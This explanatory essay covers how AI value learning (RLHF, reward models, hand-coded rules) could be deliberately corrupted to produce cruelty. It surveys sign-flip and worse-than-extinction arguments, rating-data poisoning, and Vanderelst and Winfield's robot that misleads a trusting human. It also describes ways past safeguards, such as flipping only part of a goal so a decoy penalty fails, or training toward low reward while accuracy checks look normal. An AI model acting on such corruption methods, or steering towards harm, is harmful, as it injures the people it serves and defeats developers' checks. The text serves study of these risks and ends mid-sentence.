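# Deliberate corruption of value learning: how AI systems could be taught cruelty

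## How AI systems get their values, and what would count as cruelty

Value learning is any method by which an AI system infers what to aim for from human data, choices or feedback. Chatbots get much of their manner this way. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they picked. The older alternative is hand-coding, in which programmers explicitly write goals, rules or penalties into the system. Either way the values come from people, so someone with bad intentions could try to supply worse ones. Researchers disagree about which design is easier to corrupt deliberately, and some doubt that the choice matters much.

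Suppose a rehabilitation centre has two care robots. One learned how to behave from people who watched it hand over cups and serve meals, and marked which of two attempts they liked better. The other follows rules its makers wrote about when to bring lunch and when to call a nurse. A dismissed technician with a grudge wants each robot to hurt its patient, so he has to tamper with the first robot's ratings and the second robot's rules. Does the first robot simply take on the preferences of whoever rates it? If so, is it any easier to turn cruel than a robot whose rules are in a file that somebody can open?

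Both machines are plausible. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with partial or complete paralysis videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal, and asked how fast it should move and how close it should come. In one method, participants repeatedly chose between two versions. Full coverage needed 153 comparisons, but participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at thirty minutes. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, had people teach a robot arm to hand over objects by ranking its attempts.

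In the robot arm example, each movement has measurable features, and the learning program assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of those features. It estimates the weights from the user's rankings. Nothing in this procedure specifies whether a weight should be positive or negative. If one feature measures how hard the arm shoves the cup into a person's hand, and the user keeps ranking the hardest shove first, the arm would likely learn to shove the cup.

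### Learning from comparisons

For language models, the standard version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. The developer takes a model that can only continue a piece of text and trains it on worked examples until it answers questions.
2. Raters, people whom the developer pays or invites to judge outputs, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The two answers and the label make a preference pair. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that reads an answer and returns a single number, high if raters would probably like it.
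3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

The step from labels to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

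The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Suppose the rated robot hands a patient a cup of hot tea in two attempts. In attempt A it waits until the patient has a firm grip, and in attempt B it lets go early. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. The model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer the careful handover 82 times in 100.

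A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no zero and no threshold below which an action counts as harmful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the related point that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not a measuring instrument.

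Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the label it received. For the tea, a rater who marks A as better produces a penalty of 0.20. Swapping the label raises the penalty to 1.70. The swapped label also pushes on the gap between the scores about four and a half times as hard as the genuine one, because the model gave it a lower probability. If many people rate the same pair and the model is free to fit their labels, the gap settles where the predicted probability equals the share of votes, so one bad label doesn't decide the result. But the calculation is the same whichever answer raters prefer, and many labels in favour of scalding the patient would train a reward model just as smoothly as many labels against it.

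So in a plain sense, the answer to the technician's question is yes. The score stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using", as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it. The feedback system need not involve people, since another AI model or an automatic checker can supply the labels. The ratings, comparisons, demonstrations or rewards that an AI system learns from are all called the feedback signal.

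Two things complicate that answer. First, honest labels are already messy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that reasonable raters may disagree and that some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A developer therefore can't treat every odd label as sabotage. Second, some raters are neither simply honest nor hostile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's wishes that nobody openly chose. Where groups want different things, raters can have a reason to label tactically.

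The other complication is that the reward model doesn't have the last word. In the final step, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets it out, the main model chases the score subject to a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of step one. The name for this is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In symbols, training maximises

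average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model),

where the developer picks β. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits whatever the reward model prefers. A corrupted reward has to pull against that anchor, and how far it gets depends partly on how bad the behaviour looks from where the model started.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows the first pass over internet text. Lambert lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, so the pairs still determine which kinds of answer the model learns to favour.

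### Writing the values down

A hand-coded value can be very small. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot whose user has told it to open the curtains. The program first checks whether she is dressed. If she is, the robot obeys. If she isn't, the program checks how upset she is, and the robot opens the curtains only if her distress is severe. These two checks alone rank privacy above obedience and severe distress above privacy.

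De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that looks after diabetic patients in rehabilitation. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot should explain why she can't eat now. If her glucose is low, it should instead give her an approved snack and inform the nurse. The team translated the rules into a formal model, a file that runs on a server alongside the robot's own software. The model turns sensor readings into obligations, and the robot drops its other plans to carry them out.

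In this design, the people who can change the robot's values are the experts who write and revise its rules and an administrator who maintains a configuration file and reads the logs. They can load new rules while the robot is running, which is useful when a patient's needs change but would be just as useful to the technician if he still had his password. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases and got the expected obligation in every one, which is strong evidence that the robot follows the file. If someone deleted the clause about low glucose, the same system would deny a snack to a patient on the edge of hypoglycaemia and politely explain why. To assess whether the rules themselves were good, the team consulted four academic experts.

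Rules aren't the only form. A programmer can also write a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, and have the robot choose the action with the highest expected total. A toy version for the care robot might be

U = meals served on time − 5 × minutes of pain.

This robot's concern for pain consists entirely of a minus sign and a 5 in the source code or a settings file. This is why people worry about sign flips, which are errors or edits that make a system minimise what it was meant to maximise. Anyone with permission to change the code can change the minus sign and the 5, and anyone with permission to read it can see them. That visibility is the main practical difference from the rated robot, whose values are spread over the internal numbers of a trained network, with no line that mentions pain.

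Real systems often combine written rules with learning, which places them between the two robots in the rehabilitation centre. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a home-care robot's rules both to organise its training data and as guardrails that engineers can update without fully retraining it. In the study with paralysed participants, Shankar and colleagues used a language model to turn people's spoken and typed reactions into decision trees, which expressed the learned preferences as readable rules. Some developers also train language models on written principles.

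### Cruelty, spite and things that look like them

If the technician succeeds and the patient gets hurt, has he made a cruel robot? Not necessarily.

Cruelty here means a standing preference that others suffer. The preference can be conditional, as when someone wants only enemies to suffer, or only people he thinks deserve it. It also doesn't require pleasure. A person can want an offender to suffer, work to bring it about, and feel little when it happens. The definition excludes behaviour that looks cruel but has another explanation. People at a bullfight, for example, may be there for the danger and the skill, and have too little sympathy for the bull without wanting it to be in pain. A machine has the preference if it steers towards suffering in a variety of situations and gives up other things to get it, whether or not it feels anything.

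Spite is closely related to cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The motive may be general, or aimed at those who have wronged the agent or at a particular group. If the patient gave her robot a letter to post, a spiteful robot would destroy it because she wanted it sent, even if she would never find out, while a cruel robot would destroy it to distress her and make sure that she knew. Many human cases involve both, since people who thwart others usually want to see the reaction.

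Spite might also arise with no attacker anywhere. Center on Long-Term Risk suggests four ways in which training could select for it:

- a reputation for spite makes threats credible, so that rivals give in;
- in contests where only the top score survives, harming the others is a direct way to win;
- human data contain spite, for instance when the person giving demonstrations often retaliates with nothing to gain, and the system picks it up;
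- training generalises badly in some way that nobody planned.

The argument for these is conceptual and doesn't rest on experiments that produced a spiteful system. The third is the most relevant here because it is ordinary value learning working as designed on unpleasant material.

An AI system that seems cruel might be doing any of four different things, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

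It might be producing cruel text. A model that writes a torturer's speech for a thriller has done so, and nobody is worse off.

An AI system that acts cruelly might be obeying a cruel order. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports a test in which four language models judged whether tasks for a robot were acceptable. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a user's mobility aid. Those models are long out of date, and each received the prompt only once. Still, the example is clear, because accepting the task would leave the user stranded even if the model had no wish to strand her.

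Cruelty might mean causing suffering as a side effect. Calinescu and colleagues started with a rule that their robot should call emergency services when it finds someone on the floor, with an exception for people who don't assent, to respect their autonomy. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never have called for help for the people who needed it most. A formal check exposed the flaw, and the fix was to apply the exception only to people who respond when spoken to.

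Or it might want the suffering for its own sake. Only this last is cruelty.

To tell obedient, careless and cruel systems apart, researchers have to change the circumstances and watch what the systems do. An obedient system stops when the order is withdrawn. If a painless method would achieve the same result just as easily, a careless system has no reason to reject it, but a cruel system would reject it and might even give something up to do so. An experiment that only scores what a model writes directly measures whether the text is cruel, and researchers have to infer everything else.

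The same difficulty applies to the robot trained on ratings. If hostile raters consistently reward it for letting go of the tea too early, it may learn a habit (release the cup soon), a policy of pleasing raters, or a goal (make the patient wince). All three are consistent with the same ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that comparisons leave the reward underdetermined outside the situations they cover, so we can't tell from the tea ratings how the robot will behave with bath water or with a different patient. Control over the feedback plainly gives some control over behaviour. Whether it also gives control over the system's goals is a harder question, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that.

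### Why the distinction carries weight

When one robot scalds one patient, it hardly matters to the patient which of the four was at work. It matters a great deal for systems with real power, because they could cause what some writers call a worse-than-extinction outcome, a future judged worse than everyone's death, usually because it contains vast and lasting suffering. The related term "risks of astronomical suffering", or s-risks, refers to the amount of suffering, far more than Earth has seen so far. Calling a future worse than extinction is a value judgment. A future might hold astronomical suffering and even more happiness, and people who agree on every fact about it could still disagree about whether an empty universe would be better.

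A powerful system could create suffering on that scale without being cruel, as a by-product of something else. But a system indifferent to people has no reason to keep hurting them once that stops being useful, and it may let them die, whereas a cruel system has a reason to keep its victims alive. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a spiteful system has less to lose from destructive conflict than other systems do, because it counts its opponent's losses as a gain. The center also says that preferences are likely to be harder to change than other features of a system, since an agent will generally act to preserve the ones it has. None of this shows that a few thousand bad ratings could lead to such a future. A corrupted care robot would first need far more power than care robots have, and its corruption would have to survive every later round of training.

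### Three routes

There are three main ways to corrupt a system that learns its values, and they differ in what the attacker controls. In poisoning, he controls only part of the training data or labels. For example, a technician might slip forged rating sheets into a pile that honest staff will process. With manipulated raters, the attacker controls the judgments themselves, either by becoming a rater or by influencing other raters, so none of the sheets are forged. In deliberate training, he has his own copy of a model and controls the training run. He teaches the model harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

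## The view that learning human values is the more dangerous design

Poisoning, manipulated raters and deliberate training all change what a system learns. Some writers also see a danger in what a value learner knows before anyone attacks it. To serve people well, it has to learn what they care about, and in doing so it also learns what would hurt them most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made this case in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). "Hyperexistential risk" is his name for the risk of a worse-than-extinction outcome. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across the board or more so, and powerful enough to decide how the future goes. The argument runs like this:

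1. Let V be a function that scores every possible future as humanity would score it. A system that contains V can work out which futures are best, and the same scores tell it which are worst.
2. A single minus sign separates a system that maximises V from one that maximises −V. Yudkowsky calls the two close together in design space, the imagined space of all the AI systems somebody could build, where a short distance means that a small change leads from one to the other.
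3. Most other goals are nowhere near −V. An AI that only wants paperclips may kill everyone while it rearranges the universe, but nothing in its goal picks out torment.
4. Developers make mistakes, and a careful developer's mistakes tend to land close to what he was aiming at.
5. So the makers of early AGIs shouldn't aim at V. They should build systems for limited tasks and leave the general inference of human values alone.

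Yudkowsky concedes that any AGI powerful enough to save the world differs only slightly from one that destroys it. He compares this to how a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34 differs only slightly from one that gets −34. People deal with that by preventing the error, and he thinks that's plausibly the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much narrower set, so a developer can stay well away from them, and they are bad enough that he wants to avoid even tiny probabilities of them.

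Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Changing one character in the care robot's hand-written formula turns V into −V, but a chatbot trained with RLHF has no such character. Multiplying all its internal numbers by −1 would most likely break it rather than make it cruel. The sign is in the training procedure. Someone could reverse it with a small edit, but would still have to run a good deal of training to produce a model that pursues −V.

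### Why an attacker would want a good value learner

Yudkowsky's main example is an accident in which a cosmic ray flips one bit in memory. A malicious person could cause the same kind of failure deliberately.

To make a robot cruel from scratch, the dismissed technician would have to define suffering in code. If he told the robot to maximise the reading on a patient's pain monitor, it could tamper with the monitor instead of causing pain. If he gave it a list of injuries, the list would leave out humiliation, loneliness and a mother's fear for her child. The opposite of human values is as hard to write down as the values themselves. A faithful V would spare him this work, because it would already have to score futures that contain humiliation and loneliness, and he would only have to redirect it.

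The usual protections against accidents also do less against deliberate corruption. Error-correcting memory can repair a bit flipped by a stray particle, but it doesn't prevent an employee with a password from changing the same data on purpose. A developer who deliberately reverses a sign can even use the test meant to catch that error to confirm that the change worked.

An attacker might not need access to the AI at all. Yudkowsky points out that if an AGI holds V and isn't immune to extortion, the most effective threat anyone can make against it is to bring about the outcome V ranks lowest. A rival then has a reason to prepare that outcome. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, restated the separation principle for an academic journal and found a similar problem with fallback goals. They would like powerful AIs to have a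 simple goal that takes over when the main one fails certain checks. But if that goal is to reduce suffering, other powerful AIs could create suffering to coerce the system that holds it.

Sotala and Gloor also describe how value learning could go wrong without a reversed sign or an attacker. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. A flawed learner might give values like these too much weight, or absorb people's tendency to celebrate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor offer this as a possibility and give no example of a system that did it. Still, it suggests a less noticeable form of attack, in which someone chooses whose values the system learns without changing its code.

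### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who publishes essays on his website Reducing Suffering, calls these cases near misses because developers get an AGI's values almost right, and the result is worse than if they had missed completely. His prototypical example, SignFlip, builds on Yudkowsky's scenario in which a cosmic ray flips the sign of an AGI's goal. An AGI with a perfect copy of human values is told to maximise them, but after the flip it minimises them instead and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The outcome gets worse as the copy gets more accurate. If campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, for example, the flipped system would torment insects as well.

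Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Programmers make sign errors in real training code, but he thinks developers could guard against them with sanity checks and by having separate teams each specify the values.

In his other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AGI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it makes vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. The AGI causes this suffering by mistake, not because a sign is reversed, and Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind or per galaxy than in SignFlip. A flipped sign would be much more useful to an attacker who wants people to suffer.

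He then does a short calculation about whether values that oppose suffering do more good than harm, given the chance of a flip. Call the most suffering that could possibly exist 1 unit, and suppose that by default the future contains a millionth of that, 10⁻⁶. If an AGI with an aversion to suffering works as intended, the best it can do is bring the total down to 0. If its sign flips, the total goes up to 1. With p for the probability of a flip,

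expected suffering with the aversion = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

expected suffering without it = 10⁻⁶.

So the aversion makes things worse on average whenever p is more than one in a million. If p is one in 100,000, expected suffering is ten times the default. Suffering is already rare in the default future, so the aversion can prevent only a little of it, while a flip could add a great deal. But suppose the default future also has only a millionth of the happiness it could have. A flip could then lose at most that millionth, while success could gain nearly all the rest, so giving the AGI a love of happiness increases expected happiness unless a flip is almost certain.

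Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and his figure of one millionth is only an illustration. He has no overall view on whether concern for suffering does net harm. He suspects that it does good among people who can study these problems, and that wider concern for suffering produces more such people. He is less sure that writing the concern explicitly into an AGI would do good. He also doesn't think it is obvious that near misses are worse in total than paperclip makers, whose goals would give them no reason to avoid simulating animals in agony if the simulations were useful.

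The break-even chance of a flip also depends on what happens afterward. If only one flipped system in a thousand escapes notice and causes the worst outcome, the break-even chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. People argued about roughly this in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began with a sign error at OpenAI. One participant replied that people would simply turn such a system off, as OpenAI had done. For an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended goal, the same participant put the chance that it kills everyone before anyone notices at under one in a million, and thought it would most likely fail to learn anything. Another participant lowered an estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 and was still worried. These are guesses, and the first participant admitted that the estimate was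 not lower partly because very small numbers felt uncomfortable.

That participant allowed one exception, saying the bug would be more plausible if programmers added a goal to a system that already knew a great deal about the world, but seriously doubted that AI would develop this way. Developers now do something in between. RLHF starts with a model that already knows a great deal, so the reassuring assumption of a blank slate doesn't hold. But it instils the goal gradually, which gives people time to inspect the model, though this only helps if they want to stop what they see.

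### Choices don't reveal their own sign

In all these stories, the system is given V. A real learner has to infer V from what people do, and behaviour alone does not determine whether the correct function is V or −V.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered a program that watches a person and tries to infer what she wants. They split the person into a reward function R, which gives the value she puts on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. Together, R and p produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The program sees only π and has to infer R and p from it.

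Now define a reversed planner, −p, as one that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative: −p(R) = p(−R). Give it a reversed reward and the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a nurse handing over a cup of hot tea can either wait for a firm grip or let go early, and she always waits. Two explanations fit her behavior equally well.

| Explanation | Value of waiting | Value of letting go early | How she chooses | What she does |
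|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and competent | +1 | −1 | picks the higher value | waits |
| Cruel and hopeless at it | −1 | +1 | picks the lower value | waits |

If a robot believed the bottom row, it would predict the nurse's behaviour perfectly. But rather than copy her supposed incompetence, it would use its own better planning to pursue the goal it had attributed to her, and would drop the tea on the patient in order to help her.

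More watching doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the program is told exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't identify the sensible one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes one short extra instruction, so in any reasonable programming language the two are about the same length. Some absurd explanations, such as a person who values nothing and happens to act as she does, are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of human biases is much longer than these, but they leave this as a conjecture.

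The cruel and incompetent nurse is implausible, which makes the problem seem less serious than it is. Their poker example is better. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has one unlikely pair of cards, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two possible rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet calling is sensible under either one, given what Alice would believe about Bob's cards in each case.

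To fix the sign, the program needs an assumption that doesn't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. For the nurse, it's enough to assume that people more often pick what they value than its opposite. RLHF already has this built in. The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section can be written with an extra number k in front of the difference in scores:

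P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))).

In the ordinary version, k = 1, and scores of 2.0 for the careful handover and 0.5 for the careless one gave a probability of 0.82. If k is −1 and the scores are reversed to −2.0 and −0.5, then k × (r(A) − r(B)) = −1 × (−2.0 + 0.5) = 1.5, and the probability is again 0.82. Both versions fit the labels equally well. The developer excludes the reversed one by making k positive, which is a hand-coded value of sorts in a system that supposedly learns its values from people.

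An attacker who could change the training setup could train the main model toward low reward scores instead of high ones, and the reward model would still predict raters' labels just as accurately. Anyone who read a handful of scores would spot the problem, but a developer who checked only the accuracy wouldn't. Hostile raters also exploit the assumption that high scores mark good behavior, but they don't need to change the setup.

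This doesn't mean that learners tend to drift towards −R, because the assumption that rules it out is simple and standard. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. They also think that looking inside a mind could help. For example, if Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she wants the money, provided that the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean.

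### Decoys and blunt labels

Maximizing −V leads to a hell, so one possible fix is to make the worst outcome under the system's goal something harmless instead. Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy penalty W, so that the full goal is U = V + W. W makes writing a particular, pointless string of characters on a piece of paper the worst thing that can happen.

For example, a system's utility function U could be the sum of V and W, where V runs from +100 for the best future to −100 for the worst torment, and W subtracts 1,000 if a paper with a particular string written on it exists. If the sign of U is flipped, the torment is worth +100 and the paper is worth +1,000, so the system covers the universe with paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Including W would also spare people from extortion by torment, since a blackmailer would threaten to write the string instead.

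Yudkowsky doesn't think this patch would last. People would produce the paper only because U marks it as terrible. An AGI that noticed this could most easily prevent the paper from being produced by leaving W out of its successor, which is much the same reasoning that led people to put W in. He suggests using a decoy event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once even if U didn't penalize it. The penalty would have to be small enough relative to V that the system spent only a little effort on preventing the event.

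The decoy has another weakness, which matters more for sabotage. It works only if the flip applies to all of U. If the flip applies only to V, the torment is worth +100 while the paper is still worth −1,000, so the decoy has no effect. An attacker who knows about W can flip V alone, or delete W before the flip.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the information out. In his view, an early AGI should have a limited task, avoid large effects on the world unless its operators have approved them, and never contain a full description of human values, especially the part that ranks some outcomes as worse than death. If people do teach it from labelled examples, they should give death and everything worse than death the same label. For example, a care robot with the full ranking might score recovery at +10, death at −10 and years of torture at −1,000. If the signs of those scores were reversed, the robot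 would aim for torture. With one label for "dead or worse", death and torture would both score −10, or +10 when reversed, so the robot would have no reason to make the extra effort that torture requires.

He warns that a mishap might still lead such a system to the true V. This could happen if the robot scores outcomes by a weighted sum of features, like the robot arms that people trained by ranking, and pain is one of the features. Raters who never mention torture still tell it that a sprained wrist is worse than a sore one, and a broken wrist worse than a sprain. The robot can extrapolate from these mild cases to pain of any severity. The blunt label works only if the learner treats it as a floor, which depends on how the learner generalises as well as on what the raters wrote.

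A reader commenting on a copy of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* made the more basic objection that value is mostly relative, so it is hard to picture a way of learning what people value that doesn't teach just as much about what they disvalue. To find out that someone values being free of pain, a learner has to compare that with being in pain. Preference pairs support this, since nobody can mark one answer as better without marking the other as worse. Yudkowsky's remedy can still work if developers have the learner compare only good outcomes with better ones. But as another reader pointed out, the learner then can't help with choices between very bad outcomes. It would have no preference between extinction and something worse, and it would be no use to a severely ill person who begs to die.

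### Knowing what suffering is and aiming at it

Choosing not to teach an AI human values comes too late for any system trained on human text, because a language model has already read a great deal about torture, grief and cruelty before anyone asks it to learn a value. A speaker in *Dialogue*, a 2025–2026 online exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept, made the more general claim that the most efficient way to get strategic ability turns out to involve learning basically all human concepts. The opposing thesis in that exchange is that no human or machine has yet found a natural concept of good, and that human morals fail outside familiar situations. Even if that is true, an attacker doesn't need a theory of the good, only knowledge of what hurts, which human text already contains.

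An AI's knowledge of human pain also has an advantage. In *Possible dangers of the unrestricted value learners*, Turchin worried that a powerful AI with no idea of human values might torture people or operate on their brains to learn them. An AI that has already read about pain has less need for such experiments.

So the argument has to be about what a system aims at. Tomasik says his flipped AGI would surely come to understand what people had intended, and that the question is whether it would care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes three things a system might do, which are to understand human values without expressing them, to give people usable judgments of which outcomes are good or bad, and to pursue the good outcomes. Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, could already make such judgments about as well as an average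 person. He thought people could soon query such models about any outcome and treat the answers as an adequate human value function.

If that's right, even developers who never do any value learning lose Yudkowsky's separation. Someone could hand-write a goal that uses a language model to score each outcome, then flip the sign of the score. The attacker would need neither a definition of suffering nor a value learner. A value learner would still save the attacker some work. A model that only predicts text isn't trained to favour kind outcomes over cruel ones, so the attacker would have to build the link between its judgments and its behaviour, which RLHF has already done in a model trained that way.

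How much the head start is worth depends on how hard it is to aim an AI at any goal. In Barnett's summary, MIRI's reply was that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal, and only a little in choosing the right one. If so, people who fear a deliberately cruel AI can take some bleak reassurance, because a sadist would face the same difficulty as everyone else and would probably die along with his intended victims. Barnett was more hopeful. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he found it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour generalised the way a person's might than that GPT-4 merely understood morality. But if good values are that easy to instil, bad ones may be too, and then a great deal depends on who does the training.

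Some recent experiments support the view that aiming is fairly easy, at least with today's models. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a "dial" for how evil a model is and says that relatively tiny changes to the training data produced models with broadly awful personalities. One suggested stealing cargo from ships, which is a long way from the bottom of V. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares see the same line of work as mildly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the companion site to their book about AI and extinction, they take it as a sign that training a model to behave well in one respect might make it behave well in many others.

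## The view that hand-coded values are just as easy to corrupt

If value learners are dangerous because they know what hurts people, hand-coded machines are safer only if they can do their jobs without that knowledge. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argued that hand-coded machines can't. A robot that protects someone has to predict what she will do, what will happen if it does or doesn't intervene, and which result she would prefer. A robot designed to hurt her needs the same predictions. So anyone who builds the first robot has done nearly all the work of building the second, whether or not the machine learned anything from people.

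### Three robots and one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, a street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides the ball. They imagined a player whose robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups and point to the right one. In the laboratory, they used two humanoid robots and replaced the cups with two marked spots on the floor. A red robot played the human and set off towards one of the spots, sometimes the wrong one. A blue robot played Walter and had the correct answer from the start.

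The blue robot's values came from an "Ethical Layer", a hand-written program that ran through three stages about once a second.

1. It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point to the left one, or point to the right one.
2. It predicted how each action would end. To guess where the human was going, it compared her direction of travel with the direction of each spot and took the closer match. Then it extended both robots' paths. If they would come within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance. If the blue robot pointed at a spot, the program assumed that the human would believe it and go there.
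3. It scored the predicted endings and carried out the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score used the same S-shaped function as the reward models in the first section. For each robot,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance between the place where that robot ends up and the wrong spot. A human who ends up on the wrong spot has d = 0 and scores about 0.08. If the spots are a metre apart, a human who ends up on the right one scores just under 1.

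Every action had two scores, one for the human (q_h) and one for the blue robot (q_e). A single line of code combined them into a total, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line between experiments.

| Robot | Total score | If the human heads for the right spot | If the human heads for the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | keeps out of the way | points to the right spot |
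| Competitive | q_e | goes to the right spot itself | goes to the right spot itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | points to the wrong spot | does nothing |

In the aggressive version, the minus sign turns 0.08 and 1 into −0.08 and −1. The ending in which the human loses now has the highest score, and the robot uses her trust in its pointing to lead her to it.

The aggressive robot never went to the right spot, although it had the location. Its formula doesn't include its own winnings, so it gave up nothing to hurt the player. Its behaviour is closer to spite than to cruelty, because it steers the player away from what she wanted but nothing in the program represents whether she minds.

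### Whether to build such robots at all

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured ethical robots. They considered making each robot check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse and that regulation and law would be needed. Winfield was more optimistic in *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), published on the robotics site Robohub. He thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks and that driverless cars might leave people no choice but to build them.

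Two years later Winfield had changed his mind. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), ends with serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, because someone unscrupulous might compromise it. Winfield gave his reasons in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), also on Robohub. A manufacturer might add unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, with little to deter it except the fear of exposure. If the ethics settings are adjustable, a user or a support engineer might choose harmful ones. Hard-coding the ethics is the best protection against that, but a hacker could still rewrite the rules, perhaps for an entire fleet of cars at once. Winfield considered this the most serious danger. Hackers can also attack a car without explicit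 ethics, but he thought it would be far harder to turn into a weapon. He and Vanderelst believed that an explicitly ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable" because its behaviour is concentrated in a few rules.

The experiments don't go quite that far, since nobody hacked anything and the two researchers were editing their own code. Still, Winfield came close to Yudkowsky's position from the opposite starting point. Yudkowsky didn't want early AGIs to contain a full description of what people value, and Winfield came to doubt that cars should contain even a few hand-written rules about it. If both are right, the danger comes from storing a usable account of someone's interests in a machine that can act on it, and it makes little difference whether that account was learned or written by hand.

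### The hand-written part of a learned design

A system involved in an accident at OpenAI in 2019 combined the two designs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. Raters repeatedly picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time.

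The model learned what cheerful writing was from people. But their choices affected it only through a formula that programmers had written:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to ordinary English. The team also hand-coded other preferences. In the related task of summarising articles and forum posts, the program gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break in the required place, whatever a rater might have thought of it.

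While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally the result would have been gibberish. Reversing the whole formula gives

−r + β × log(π / ρ),

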